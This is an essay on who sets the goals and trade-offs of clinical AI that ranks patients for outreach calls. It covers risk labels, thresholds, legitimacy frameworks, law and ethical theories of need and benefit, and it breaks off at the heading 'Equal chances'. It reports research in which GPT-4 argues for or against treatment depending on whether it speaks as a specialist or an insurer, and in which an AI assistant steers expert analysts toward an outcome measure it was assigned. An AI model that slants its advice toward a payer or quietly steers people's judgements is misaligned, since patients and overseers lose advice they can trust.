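# Setting the Values of Clinical AI: Who Defines Good Care for a Patient Population, and How Trade-offs Are Specified

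## Where value judgements enter a system that ranks patients

A population health programme organises care for everyone on a list of patients, including those who have not asked for help. *Population health management*, a guide from NHS England, the body that oversees England's public health service, describes this as a shift from responding once someone is unwell to acting earlier. The guide's aims include preventing illness, keeping people out of hospital, narrowing health inequalities and lowering the cost per patient. One phone call to a patient often serves all of these aims, but sometimes they favour different patients and someone has to choose between them.

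Much of that choosing now happens inside software. In England, one commercial method sorts nearly 9 million patients, almost one person in six, according to a supplier's figure in Health Tech Digital's *Population health analytics now embedded across almost 9 million NHS patients*. In the United States, the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, scores its primary care patients every week.

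Someone must first decide which patients are on the list. *Population health management within the primary care context*, a review from March 2026, found that some practices count only the patients who attend, while others are responsible for everyone in an area or an insurance plan. The first approach leaves out people who never see a doctor.

### Why there are fewer calls than patients

Outreach is contact that the health service starts, such as a nurse's call. The call costs less than the care that follows it. *Care Coordination for High-Need, High-Cost Commercially Insured Patients* describes a trial in which nurses phoned each patient up to four times. Patients who agreed to take part then received a medicines review, an assessment of clinical and social risks, help with anything urgent, a personal care plan and regular contact over the following 60 days.

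Work like this limits how many people one nurse can look after. At UW Health, a large health system in Wisconsin, each case manager in an intensive programme had main responsibility for 20 to 25 patients, while each nurse in a lighter programme that followed had 75 (Smith, Yu and colleagues, 2022, *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events*). Programmes in Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, typically aim to reach about 3% to 5% of members (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*). A plan with 100,000 members would therefore offer help to between 3,000 and 5,000 of them.

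AI may ease the limit on how many patients a health system can call. Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025), in *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, argue that software able to hold a spoken conversation lets health systems contact whole populations for the first time. Early use is patchy. In *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management*, Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) studied 4,415 calls between patients and their own company's agent, and 49% of the calls ran to the end. Problems found during a call also need follow-up. Adams and colleagues want the software to hand urgent or uncertain cases to clinicians, who are in short supply, so automated calling would probably lengthen the wait for a nurse.

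### From patient records to the call list

A ranking system starts with the data a health service already holds. The Veterans Affairs score uses age and other personal details, diagnoses, vital signs, medicines, laboratory results and past use of care, according to *Automated EHR score to predict COVID-19 outcomes*. A statistical model turns these data into a risk score, the predicted chance of a bad event, such as an emergency admission, if the service does nothing extra. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* explains that Veterans Affairs then converts this chance into a rank from 0 to 99. A patient ranked 97 is at higher risk than nearly everyone else, but the rank doesn't show how high that risk is. Patients in the top 5% have an almost 20% chance of a hospital stay within 90 days, according to *Use of General Primary Care, Specialized Primary Care*,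 so about four in five will stay out of hospital during that time.

The system next sets a cutoff and sends staff the names of patients who score above it. The intensive programme in Wisconsin computed scores monthly and flagged anyone with more than a 13% chance of admission or death within six months. Nurses or social workers screened the flagged patients with an assessment tool before enrolling them, and family doctors could refer patients whom the score had missed. NHS England also wants a person involved at this last stage, because matching someone to the right help generally takes information that the medical record lacks.

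The order of names on a ranked list largely determines which patients a care team attends to first. In a Washington State programme that Sheth and colleagues studied, care teams received a ranked list each month without knowing which of two methods had produced it. The researchers withheld this to keep their comparison fair, but it also means that a nurse can work down such a list for months without knowing what it ranks patients by.

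### Where someone has to choose

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, argue that value judgements enter such systems when people turn a broad aim into a problem that a computer can solve. They quote a warning that teams make many of these decisions early and quickly and rarely revisit them. A system that ranks patients involves at least six such decisions.

Value judgements first enter in the goal, which states in words what the programme should achieve for the population. A goal such as "improve health and reduce inequalities" is common, but it leaves open what to do when the two conflict. Rival theories of what the goal should be long predate computers.

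A model can't learn from a goal stated only in words, so developers have to pick a label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the goal and that the model learns to predict. Veterans Affairs calculates its score for six labels: admission, death, or either of the two, each within 90 days or within a year. Ranking patients by their risk of death will produce a different list from ranking them by their risk of admission. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that many US programmes have instead predicted spending. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that one such tool gave Black patients the same score as White patients who were considerably less sick.

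Choosing a label also involves a less visible choice, whether to predict patients' risk with or without the programme's help. A patient whom nurses kept out of hospital last year looks safe in the records, so a programme that wants to know who is at risk without its help has to correct for the help already given. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked AI models to write the code for such predictions. Given a healthcare task and no hint about the problem, the five newest models made the correction in 3 of 150 answers. Human reviewers may not catch the omission. Zhang and Coston cite a study by the AI company Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts accepted the outcome measure that their AI assistant had been randomly assigned to favour.

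Designers must also decide whether to rank patients by risk or by expected benefit, which is the predicted risk without help minus the predicted risk with it. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, whose predicted costs are very high but for whom a care coordinator can do little. Someone who has just started insulin or a blood thinner may have modest predicted costs but a great deal to gain from a pharmacist's call. Ranking by benefit seems sensible in these two cases, but it becomes contentious when the sickest patients on a list are conscious and want help, and the system predicts that help will change little.

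A programme with more than one goal needs weights, which are numbers that set how much each goal counts against the others. Designers often set these numbers without calling them weights. According to *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy*, North Carolina's Medicaid programme used to choose patients by points. A patient earned points for being among the most expensive, for having diabetes or heart failure, for taking eight or more medicines and for earlier hospital visits. The ratio of cost points to illness points helped determine the balance between serving the budget and serving the sick. From 2011 the programme replaced the points with an indicator of unexpectedly high costs from preventable hospital visits, which changed that balance. An equity weight makes a gain count for more when it goes to a worse-off group. Leaving it out is also a value judgement, because it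 amounts to giving everybody a weight of one.

The threshold is the score above which the system acts. Researchers using the Veterans Affairs score have defined "high risk" as the 95th percentile and above in *Use of General Primary Care, Specialized Primary Care*, as the top tenth in *Two-year change in latent classes of comorbidity among high-risk Veterans*, and as 85 or higher in *Risk of Hospital Readmissions*. Lowering the threshold from 95 to 85 roughly triples the number of people above it. The system then misses fewer people who need help, but nurses spend more time on people who would have been fine without it. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* points out that two developers with the same database will build different models if they weigh missed patients and false alarms differently, and that designers of clinical models often follow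 doctors in preferring false alarms.

Part of setting the threshold is arithmetic. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 people, each with a 10% chance of asking for a service unprompted and a 60% chance after a message. With 40 places to fill, the programme should message the 60 people with the highest scores, which yields 36 requests from them and 4 from the rest. With 10 places, it should message only 30, because extra requests from people lower on the list would crowd out those above them. The calculation needs a value for serving each person, which has to come from outside the calculation.

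Some systems plan a sequence of calls over weeks or months by maximising a reward function, a formula that gives each result a number. If the formula gives credit for every answered call, the schedule will shift towards people who are more likely to answer. If it gives more weight to an admission next month than to one next year, the schedule will favour urgent cases over slow ones. The goal, label, weights, thresholds and limits make up the system's specification.

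### Why more data do not settle the matter

Each of these choices depends partly on facts, which better data can improve, and partly on value judgements. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) draws on medical decision analysis, which has roots in the 1950s and separates the probability of an outcome from its utility, the value that someone places on it. The paper describes a 14-year-old boy, short for his age with no known cause, who might take growth hormone. A model can estimate the chance that two years of daily injections will add two centimetres. The boy, his parents, his doctor and his insurer may still disagree about whether the extra height is worth the injections, without any of them being wrong about the medicine.

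Suppose a model could predict exactly what would happen to every patient on a programme's list with a call and without one. It could then calculate, for any set of calls, how many admissions they would avert, how much money they would save and which patients would benefit. These predictions would still give no reason to prefer a set of calls that averts more admissions to one that does more for people who die young. That preference requires a value judgement, which records of past events do not contain. Training the model on past decisions would only copy the priorities of whoever made them.

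Data are still relevant to disputes over values. If one group comes out ahead on every goal, nobody has to weigh the goals against each other. Surveys can also measure what patients and the public care about, and health economists have run them for decades. But the results only show what people think. Somebody still has to decide whose opinions to collect and what to do when, as Yu and colleagues note, the average view of a group differs from that of the individual patient. Whoever decides needs legitimate authority, which means that the people affected have reason to accept their right to decide even when they disagree with the decision.

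### An example programme

The programme below and its numbers are invented. It can call 1,000 people a year and has 3,000 on its list, divided into three equal groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who they are | People with several long-term illnesses | People who have just started a risky medicine | People in deprived areas with little recorded care |
| Number of people | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
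| Chance of admission this year without a call | 40% | 15% | 12% |
| Chance of admission this year with a call | 38% | 9% | 8% |
| Admissions averted by calling the whole group | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Expected spending per person | $30,000 | $9,000 | $4,000 |
| Life expectancy | Longer than C | Longer than B's neighbours in C | Shortest of the three |

People in groups A and B can expect to live longer than people in group C. In this simplified example, everyone answers the phone, nobody goes into hospital more than once, and the members of each group are alike.

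Each group has counterparts in real programmes. Group B resembles the patients newly on insulin or blood thinners whom Sheth and colleagues describe. Group C resembles people in the more deprived areas around Bristol who, according to NHS England's *Reducing healthcare inequalities using population health management*, tend to die earlier and have on average ten fewer years of good health. A local scheme offered medication reviews to over 100 of those at risk of heart failure. In practice, the figures for such a group would be the least certain in the table. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that people with poor access to care have sparse records, which tend to lead models to underestimate their needs. The example nevertheless takes all the figures as true.

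If the programme ranks patients by expected spending, group A fills the call list because its members will cost $30 million, compared with $9 million for group B and $4 million for group C. Ranking by risk score produces the same list, since without calls 400 people in group A will go into hospital, compared with 150 in group B and 120 in group C. The calls prevent 20 of group A's 400 admissions.

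Ranking by admissions averted puts group B first, because 1,000 calls cut its admissions by 60, from 150 to 90. If the programme instead prioritises people with the lowest life expectancy, it calls group C, where the same number of calls cuts admissions by 40, from 120 to 80.

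## Deciding who has the authority to set the goals

Whichever ranking the example programme uses, two of its three groups go without calls. Whoever makes that choice needs legitimate authority.

*From General Principles to Procedural Values* (Nyrup, 2021) distinguishes having the authority to set goals from making the morally right decision. Someone who believes a defendant is guilty can accept an acquittal if the trial was fair, and a dictator who gives out food in a famine does the right thing but still has no legitimate authority. Authority and right decisions are still connected, because people have reason to doubt a procedure that keeps producing terrible results.

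### Who could claim the right to decide

Patients have the most obvious claim to set the goals, since they are the ones who end up in hospital. Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, bases this claim on the principle from democratic theory that people significantly affected by a decision should have a part in making it, directly or indirectly. In a consulting room, doctors respect that claim by explaining the trade-off and asking for the patient's consent. Nyrup points out that this only works when one patient is weighing things that matter to that patient. Calling someone in group B means not calling someone in group C, and neither can consent for the other. If everybody had to agree, one person could block the whole programme.

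Voting has its own problem, which is that a majority can disregard a minority. Suppose the 3,000 people on the example list vote in their own interest, and groups A and B agree to take 500 calls each. They win by 2,000 votes to 1,000, and group C gets no calls. The calls avert 10 admissions in group A and 30 in group B, 20 fewer in total than if group B had received every call. Nyrup gives a real case of a minority whose reasons a majority could easily miss. During the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, gay activists at first resisted the reporting of infections by name because they thought a breach of privacy was more likely to lead to discrimination than with other diseases. Nyrup says a collective decision should respond to such reasons, but doesn't say they must always win.

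Clinicians can base their claim to set the goals on their medical knowledge and duty of care. Isaac Kohane, who teaches biomedical informatics at Harvard and edits a journal on medical AI, considers ethical leadership from within the profession more important than regulation. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes a case he uses to support this view. A researcher gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the details of a short boy with low growth hormone. The model recommended treatment when told to answer as a children's hormone specialist, but made a scientific case for refusing it when told to answer as an insurer's representative. Kohane worries that hospitals will end up with tools that favor insurers.

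But doctors disagree among themselves, and each has a duty to particular patients. A specialist whose patients are mostly in group A has good professional reasons to want calls for group A, and a family doctor in a deprived area has equally good reasons to want them for group C. Such disagreement makes another of Kohane's experiments hard to interpret. Kohane alone decided which patient to put first in each of 200 pairs of simulated cases, then checked how often three AI models made the same choice. Agreement dropped in the ambiguous cases, especially where both patients had acute needs. The models may have been wrong in those cases, but a second doctor might also have disagreed with Kohane, and one doctor's choices aren't enough to tell which. The software also changes the doctor's position. According to Stanford Medicine's *Researchers say use of AI in medicine raises ethical questions*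 (2018), an algorithm's predictions bring a third party into the consultation, so the patient is now dealing with a health system as well as a doctor.

Hospital managers and payers have to make the budget last. *Setting priorities in health care organizations* considers board members and senior administrators in Canada, who must choose between competing uses of money because demand for care exceeds their resources. Managers and payers can also see across all three groups, which a single clinic can't. But an organisation that saves money from a decision is badly placed to judge whether that decision is fair. Kohane estimates that a 3% fall in the rate at which insurers authorise care, if applied across a whole system, could redirect billions of dollars. The bioethicist David Magnus warned in Stanford Medicine's *Stanford researchers probe the ethics of using artificial intelligence in medicine*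 (2018) that health algorithms might reflect "different, conflicting interests".

Char's *Development of a Method for Identifying Ethical Considerations Arising from Healthcare AI* gives a concrete example of such a conflict. An interviewee recalled a request to predict which patients had 24 hours or less to live. Staff would then place those patients under observation without admitting them, so their deaths would not count in the figures. The interviewee found the idea sickening. The philosopher Leonard Fleck makes a broader complaint, summarised in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Just Caring*, that American health care is rationed invisibly and that public anger about rationing falls on government officials while private insurers escape it. Fleck wants societies to set limits on care openly.

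Software developers are sometimes the only people who know there is a choice to make. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, observes that a data scientist who tries to remove discrimination from a model has to write moral and political constraints into it in mathematical form, which few patients or managers could do. Choosing the right constraint takes a different skill, however, and Wong notes that researchers rarely consult the public when they pick a definition of fairness. Some developers are also new to medicine and, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Identifying Potential Barriers to and Enablers of Development of Ethical Machine Learning*, may not recognise its ethical pitfalls. Developers should therefore have to explain the options, but their expertise is a poor reason to let them choose.

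Elected governments can claim a mandate from everyone, including people who never see a doctor. Staszewski (2012), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, denies that this mandate extends to individual policies, arguing that elections do not hold officials to account for specific decisions and that there are overwhelming reasons to think they never will. It is hard to imagine an election being decided by whether a hospital's model predicts spending or admissions. A government can set limits for every programme, but someone closer to each programme will have to decide the rest.

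These objections count against giving any one party final authority, but none of them shows that a party should have no say. If all five have a partial claim, how they decide together matters as much as who takes part.

### Accountability for reasonableness

The best-known attempt to describe a fair way of deciding comes from the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin. In *Accountability for reasonableness*, Daniels (2000) explains why they looked for a procedure that people could accept as fair while still disagreeing about principles. Some countries with universal health care had set up national commissions to write principles for setting priorities, but critics found the principles too general and unclear to use. People also disagree about the principles for respectable reasons. Some would give more priority to the worst off than others would, and some would let smaller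 benefits to many people together outweigh a larger benefit to a few, while others would not.

Their framework has four conditions. Under the publicity condition, decision-makers must make their decisions and reasons public, because nobody should have to accept a decision that affects their well-being without knowing the grounds for it. Under the relevance condition, those reasons must be ones that "fair-minded" people would accept as relevant to meeting a population's health needs with limited resources. Fair-minded people here are those who want to find terms of cooperation that they can justify to each other. Under the revision and appeals condition, people must be able to challenge a decision, and decision-makers must be able to change it when new evidence or arguments turn up. The enforcement condition requires voluntary or public regulation to make sure that the other three are met.

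Relevance doesn't require agreement. Nyrup explains that someone can think a committee gave too much weight to cost and still recognise that cost, need and benefit were the right things to consider. If members still disagree after discussion, they may vote. The usual way to test whether reasons are relevant is to involve a wide range of the people affected, and how many of them take part seems to matter. Daniels draws this lesson from a study of two committees that decided on new treatments, in which the cardiac committee's one lay member was less effective than the cancer committee's three. Two committees are weak evidence for a general rule, but a hospital that puts a single patient on an AI committee should probably expect little from doing so.

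Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, list the health systems of Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Sweden among those that explicitly apply the framework. In the United States, they name Kaiser Permanente, a large insurer and hospital group, and Veterans Affairs, whose weekly risk scores the previous section described. The framework also shaped how NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, takes account of social values.

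Most of this experience comes from decisions about whether to pay for a new drug or device. In an appendix to a National Academies report, Daniels notes that American managed care organisations generally make such decisions without comparing one treatment with another. A committee decides whether a treatment is good enough and can approve several in a row. An outreach programme with 1,000 calls has to compare patients, because adding one to a full list means removing another. Daniels said in 2000 that the committees in the study had not faced this harder task of comparing quite different benefits to different groups under a fixed budget. The framework is therefore less tested for call lists than its reputation suggests.

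### A bought risk score against the four conditions

Suppose a hospital buys a risk score from a software company. The company has trained the score to predict spending and keeps the formula secret. The hospital can choose only the threshold. Nurses call every patient who scores above it, and patients never learn that they have a score.

This arrangement fails the publicity condition. The hospital could partly fix this without seeing the formula, by publishing the label, the threshold and its reasons for buying the product. Binns thinks that knowing what a system is meant to achieve can matter more than knowing how it reaches each result. Wong also asks for a plain-language statement of what the system will do to different groups. For the example programme, the statement could say that group A will receive all the calls and that groups B and C will have 100 admissions between them that calls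 could have averted. Some companies would struggle to write such a statement because they lack the necessary patient data or can't legally use it. Pamuk's doubt, in *Beyond Transparency*, is that even full disclosure leaves citizens dependent on experts to tell them what it means.

Whether the score meets the relevance condition depends on the reason the hospital can give. The hospital might say that it calls people with high predicted costs because the savings will pay for other patients' care. Someone in group C could accept that reason as relevant but still dispute it, since by the programme's own figures calls to group A avert the fewest admissions. If the hospital can only say that the product came that way, it hasn't given a reason about health needs. A hospital that never discussed the label has no better reason to give, so it fails the condition.

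Appeals are harder to arrange for a call list than for an insurance claim. An insurer normally tells patients when it refuses a claim, but a hospital doesn't tell patients when it decides not to call them, so they don't know there is a decision to challenge. A successful appeal would also take a call away from another patient who had no chance to reply. Referral by a family doctor, which the Wisconsin programme allowed, gives patients an indirect way to get a call. It might be better for a patients' group to appeal against the policy itself by asking the hospital to replace the label for everyone. But here only the company can replace the label. The hospital can move the threshold or stop using the score, so it cannot offer much of a remedy and fails this condition too.

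Enforcement requires somebody who can insist on the other three conditions. Wong thinks that private firms need public regulation for this, because they answer directly to shareholders and only indirectly to anyone else. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023), in *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, add that the public should have standing in court and a chance to contest both a company's documentation and the judgments that others make about it. Before it signs the contract, the hospital can also refuse to buy a score unless the company discloses the label and agrees to change it on request.

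### Objections to the procedure

People who disagree about principles can also disagree about procedures. Charlton and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical canary*, argue that this weakens the whole strategy of relying on procedures, because a decision loses legitimacy if some people think the procedure is unfair. For example, a patient in group C might object to a committee with equal numbers from all three groups because they think people with the shortest lives should have more seats. Nyrup defends the strategy by arguing that stakeholders who share a commitment to accountability and reasonableness have good reason to accept procedures built on those values. It seems plausible that more people agree on giving reasons and hearing appeals than on how much priority the worst off should get, but this is an empirical claim that could be false in a particular place.

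A second group of critics objects to the relevance condition. Wong reports the complaint that Daniels and Sabin never properly define "fair-minded". They compare fair-minded people to footballers who accept the rules because the rules make for a good game, which doesn't help much in deciding which arguments a committee may hear. Charlton and colleagues note that the condition has also been criticised for excluding some kinds of reasons, such as religious ones. Badano (2018) thinks it allows too many. Cost-effectiveness calculations can sacrifice an individual's interests for the sake of a group, and where values conflict, the framework leaves members to rely on their intuitions, so custom and vested interests can influence the result.

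Badano's remedy is to require decision-makers to look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept, which in practice means choosing the option that is most acceptable to the people who like it least. In the example programme, a call lowers the chance of admission by 2 percentage points in group A, 6 in group B and 4 in group C. If the programme calls group B, the largest loss among those left out is the 4 points that group C misses. If it calls either of the other groups, group B misses 6 points. Calling group B therefore keeps the strongest complaint as mild as possible. But the strength of a complaint could instead depend on how badly off people are. Group A then has the strongest complaint if the measure is risk of admission, and group C has it if the measure is length of life. Someone has to decide what makes a complaint strong before the rule can be applied. Wong, who favours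 Badano's version, accepts that it supplies no standard for deciding between competing claims and values it for directing attention to the most vulnerable.

Rid (2009), in *Justice and procedure*, asks whether following the four conditions makes a decision fair as well as legitimate, and does not find that it clearly does. Any result of a properly run lottery is fair. Rid thinks the framework resembles a lottery only loosely and suggests the name "constrained pure procedural justice", in which the procedure settles what is fair within certain limits. Daniels and Sabin accept such limits, since they say no decision may be discriminatory. Rid also concludes that the conditions need more detail before they can reliably produce fair decisions. Daniels expected some of that detail to come from practice, as committees worked out acceptable reasons over time by dealing with real cases and the public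 learned from them. This is a reasonable reply for a committee that meets for years, but it is less help to a hospital about to sign its first contract.

The objection about power seems the most serious for outreach. A committee can publish its reasons, hear from everyone and still do what its most powerful members wanted, and the procedure then makes the result look better than it is. The people in group C are the least likely to have the time, confidence or contacts to take part. Nyrup describes two conditions that later writers added in response. Inclusiveness requires explicit input from everyone affected, and empowerment requires active steps to reduce gaps in knowledge and power between decision-makers and everyone else. Nyrup also suggests that committees should ask whether a technology is aimed at the right problem. In the example programme, that might mean asking why group C has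 so little recorded care before ranking its members by their records.

### What kinds of reason should count

Binns approaches the relevance problem from political philosophy, defining an organisation as accountable if it must justify its conduct to somebody and may face a sanction when the justification is inadequate. This leaves open whose standards apply. A bank might defend its refusal of a loan by pointing to its software's past success, and the applicant might reject the methods behind the software. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards prevail, but if the applicant's do, one person with unusual views can condemn even the most accurate and responsible system.

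Binns's solution is for organisations to justify their algorithms by public reason, an idea from Rousseau and Kant that John Rawls revived in the twentieth century. This requires rules to be justifiable by principles that all reasonable people in a society can share, without relying on beliefs that some of them reasonably reject. Binns borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that even if the Pope knows God's will, it would be wrong to force atheists to follow rules justified only by Catholic doctrine. The shared principles might include equal basic liberty and equality of opportunity.

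For an outreach programme, this would rule out ranking patients by how much revenue they bring to the hospital's owners, unless the hospital could connect the revenue to somebody's care. It would also rule out some complaints. Binns imagines a tenant whom landlords favoured because of religion until a fairer scoring system ended that advantage. The tenant has no grievance that others need to respect. Similarly, people in group A who have received calls for years because their care is expensive would need a better argument for keeping the calls than being used to them.

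Public reason does not settle the choice between groups B and C, because reasonable people can share either the goal of preventing as many admissions as possible or the goal of helping those with the shortest lives. A committee would still have to choose, perhaps by Daniels and Sabin's procedure. Shared principles can also be bad if a whole society has absorbed the same prejudice.

Binns considers the objection that all this is unnecessary in a democracy, where public reason has already shaped the laws that organisations must obey. Binns replies that legislators can't foresee how every system will develop, and that an organisation which has to justify a system must first spell out its goals and the limits on pursuing them. Software may make this easier. According to *Predictably unequal*, handing the decision back to a human would obscure unfairness rather than solve it, whereas other people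 can inspect a formal prediction. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, warns against inspecting only the formula, because an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people, so even a perfectly calibrated score won't help group C if nobody has budgeted for nurses to call them.

### Who decides in practice

In July 2020, Stanford Hospital began using a model that estimates each admitted patient's risk of dying within a set period, according to WBUR's *Smarter health* (2022). It is meant to find patients who may need advance care planning, a conversation about the treatment they would want if they became seriously ill. *Developing a delivery science for artificial intelligence in healthcare* explains that the developers chose the risk of death as a stand-in for whether a patient might benefit from palliative care.

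Char and colleagues interviewed 17 people connected to this tool, including its designers, clinicians who used it, administrators and patients. The method assumes that ethical problems are most likely where the parties would make a design decision differently, which Char calls a values collision. The researchers found five collisions, over how to bring the predictions into end-of-life care, who should receive them, how to trade benefits against harms, whether the designers owed patients and clinicians a fiduciary duty (a duty to put their interests first), and whether to protect early research from outside pressure such as news coverage. Patients, clinicians and designers all disagreed with one another about who should receive a prediction. Patients and designers also disagreed about what to do when a prediction is correct but a planning conversation would be inappropriate.

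The design team responded by looking at other ways to introduce the predictions, making clear that they had evaluated the tool only for advance care planning, and shielding the research from scrutiny until they had finished their studies of outcomes. The publicity condition has no exemption for early use, and the model was already running in a hospital with patients, although there is a case for not publicising unfinished research. Seventeen interviews at one hospital can show that such disagreements exist, but not how common they are. The design team also chose which of them to act on, so the exercise let patients give their views but gave them no authority over the decisions. Li (2022) lists the expertise that a hospital's AI team must have, from data science and clinical informatics to software and clinical operations, but the list does not include patients.

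In the United States, companies outside the hospital set many of the goals for clinical AI. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 national survey in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those used models from the company that supplied their electronic records. Among the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias. A hospital can make both checks without asking whether the model predicts the right thing, so these figures probably overstate how many hospitals have examined the goal.

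Members of the public have had a few chances to give their views. In *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses*, Victor and Bélisle-Pipon reviewed 115 papers on values in medical AI and found 44 conflicts between values, the most common being between a system's accuracy and people's ability to understand it. One method they describe for settling these conflicts is the citizens' jury, in which a group of people learns about an issue, deliberates and reaches a conclusion. Van der Veer and colleagues published a study in 2021 of two such juries they held in the United Kingdom, each with 18 jurors who met for five days. The jurors chose between AI systems that were more accurate and systems that were easier to explain. They preferred accuracy in the two health care scenarios but valued explanation at least as much in the two scenarios from outside health care.

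These juries suggest that people with no technical background can work through a technical trade-off in a week, and that their answers depend on the setting. But only 36 people took part, and the organisers asked them what kind of system to use, not whom it should help. The US transplant network has consulted the public on whom to help, in exercises where people weighed the goals for allocating organs. A jury for the example programme could do the same with the three groups, as long as the hospital said beforehand what it would do with the verdict.

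### Who answers in law

US and EU law largely let the organisations that build or run these systems choose the goals, but hold particular organisations responsible for some of the results. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform, forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", automated or not. The rule gave hospitals and other covered organisations until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination.

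The duty falls on the hospital even if it bought the tool. Nearly every risk score uses age, so the hospital with the secret formula would have to look into its score if the score supports decisions about care. It would not have to justify predicting spending unless that choice led to discrimination on one of the listed grounds, which do not include living in a deprived area. People in group C would have a claim under the rule only if they could connect their lack of calls to a listed ground such as race or disability.

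The EU's AI Act splits responsibility between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. The supplier must manage risks, check the quality of its data and document the system. The user must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for health care services, and systems that triage emergency patients. It less clearly covers a list of people to phone, since those lower down remain eligible for ordinary care. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). In the meantime, as Binns notes, EU data protection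 law lets people ask for the logic behind automated decisions about them. Lawyers dispute how much explanation the law requires, and a hospital could argue that a nurse who works down a ranked list makes the decisions personally.

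## Choosing the goal: need, benefit, savings or equality

Whoever has the authority to set a programme's goal can draw on decades of debate among philosophers and health economists. Reasonable people support each of the main options. Transplant services have had to choose between them more openly than most of medicine, because a liver that goes to one patient can't go to another.

### Helping the sickest first

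A programme that prioritises need helps the people who would do worst without it. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, sets out the case for this in liver transplantation: the sickest people have no time to wait, the rule is easy to understand, and doctors can predict who is most likely to die without a transplant. Most national schemes work this way, and Canadian Blood Services' *Liver listing and allocation forum* (2016) recommended it for Canada. Prioritising need also fits what ethicists call the rule of rescue, which is that people feel bound to save someone in immediate danger even when the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

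Prioritising by need looks wrong when help can do little for the sickest. *Benefit in liver transplantation* notes that the most urgent patients are often so ill by the time of the operation that they have lower survival rates afterwards. *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* warns that a sickest-first rule with no upper limit on severity can lead to futile transplants. In the example programme, Group A is the sickest, and calls prevent few of its admissions.

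Some economists define need as the capacity to benefit, so a person whom no treatment can help doesn't need treatment, however ill they are. This makes need and benefit the same goal and hides the conflict between them. It is clearer to keep the everyday meaning, in which need is how badly off someone will be without help.

### The greatest total health gain

A programme that aims for the most benefit picks the patients whose gains add up to the largest total. To compare a longer life with a less painful one, it needs a common unit, and health economists mostly use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is a year of life in full health. Economists score each state of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death, then multiply the score by the years a person spends in that state. Ten extra years at a score of 0.7 make 7 QALYs. Someone with four years to live whose score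 rises from 0.5 to 0.75 for those years gains 1 QALY.

Which group ranks first can depend on the unit used to measure benefit. In the example programme, calling group B averts 60 admissions and calling group C averts 40. If people in group B recover quickly and lose only 0.1 QALYs per admission, while people in group C lose 0.2, then calling group B gains 6 QALYs and calling group C gains 8. A committee that has agreed to maximise benefit therefore still has to choose between averted admissions and QALYs.

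This goal is attractive because it counts everyone's health equally and leaves as little avoidable illness as possible. For a person on the list who doesn't know which group they belong to, a programme that calls group B cuts the chance of admission by 2 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points if it calls group C. That person would have a selfish reason to choose group B.

In 1990 Oregon drew up a list of treatments for its Medicaid programme, ranked largely by QALYs gained per dollar. In the draft, this goal put capping teeth above surgery for appendicitis, because a cap costs so little that the same money could help many more people. Officials withdrew the list and reworked it. Disabled people have a different complaint, which is that quality adjustment can push them down the ranking. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues mention this briefly in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm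 systematically exclude younger patients?* Under this adjustment, ten more years for someone whose health scores 0.7 count for less than ten more years for someone in full health, even though both may value their lives equally. The Affordable Care Act bars Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, from using a QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. It differs from sickest-first because the size of the gain still counts, and because "worse off" can refer to a person's whole life as well as their present health. Unlike a prioritarian, an egalitarian who values equality for its own sake has some reason to welcome a change that makes healthy people sicker and helps nobody, because it narrows the gap.

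In the 1990s the health economist Alan Williams adapted the idea to health services. He argued that everyone has a claim to a "fair innings", meaning a life of roughly normal length, and that people likely to fall short of it should get priority. This principle favours group C, and many people would accept 20 more admissions elsewhere to help that group.

They might not accept 59 more, but a strict rule of priority for the shortest lives would still send every call to group C if those calls averted one admission instead of 40. An equity weight prevents this by limiting how much extra a gain to group C can count. People also disagree about who is worse off. A fair-innings rule considers only that an 80-year-old has had a long life, even if they have spent the past year in constant pain.

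### Equal chances

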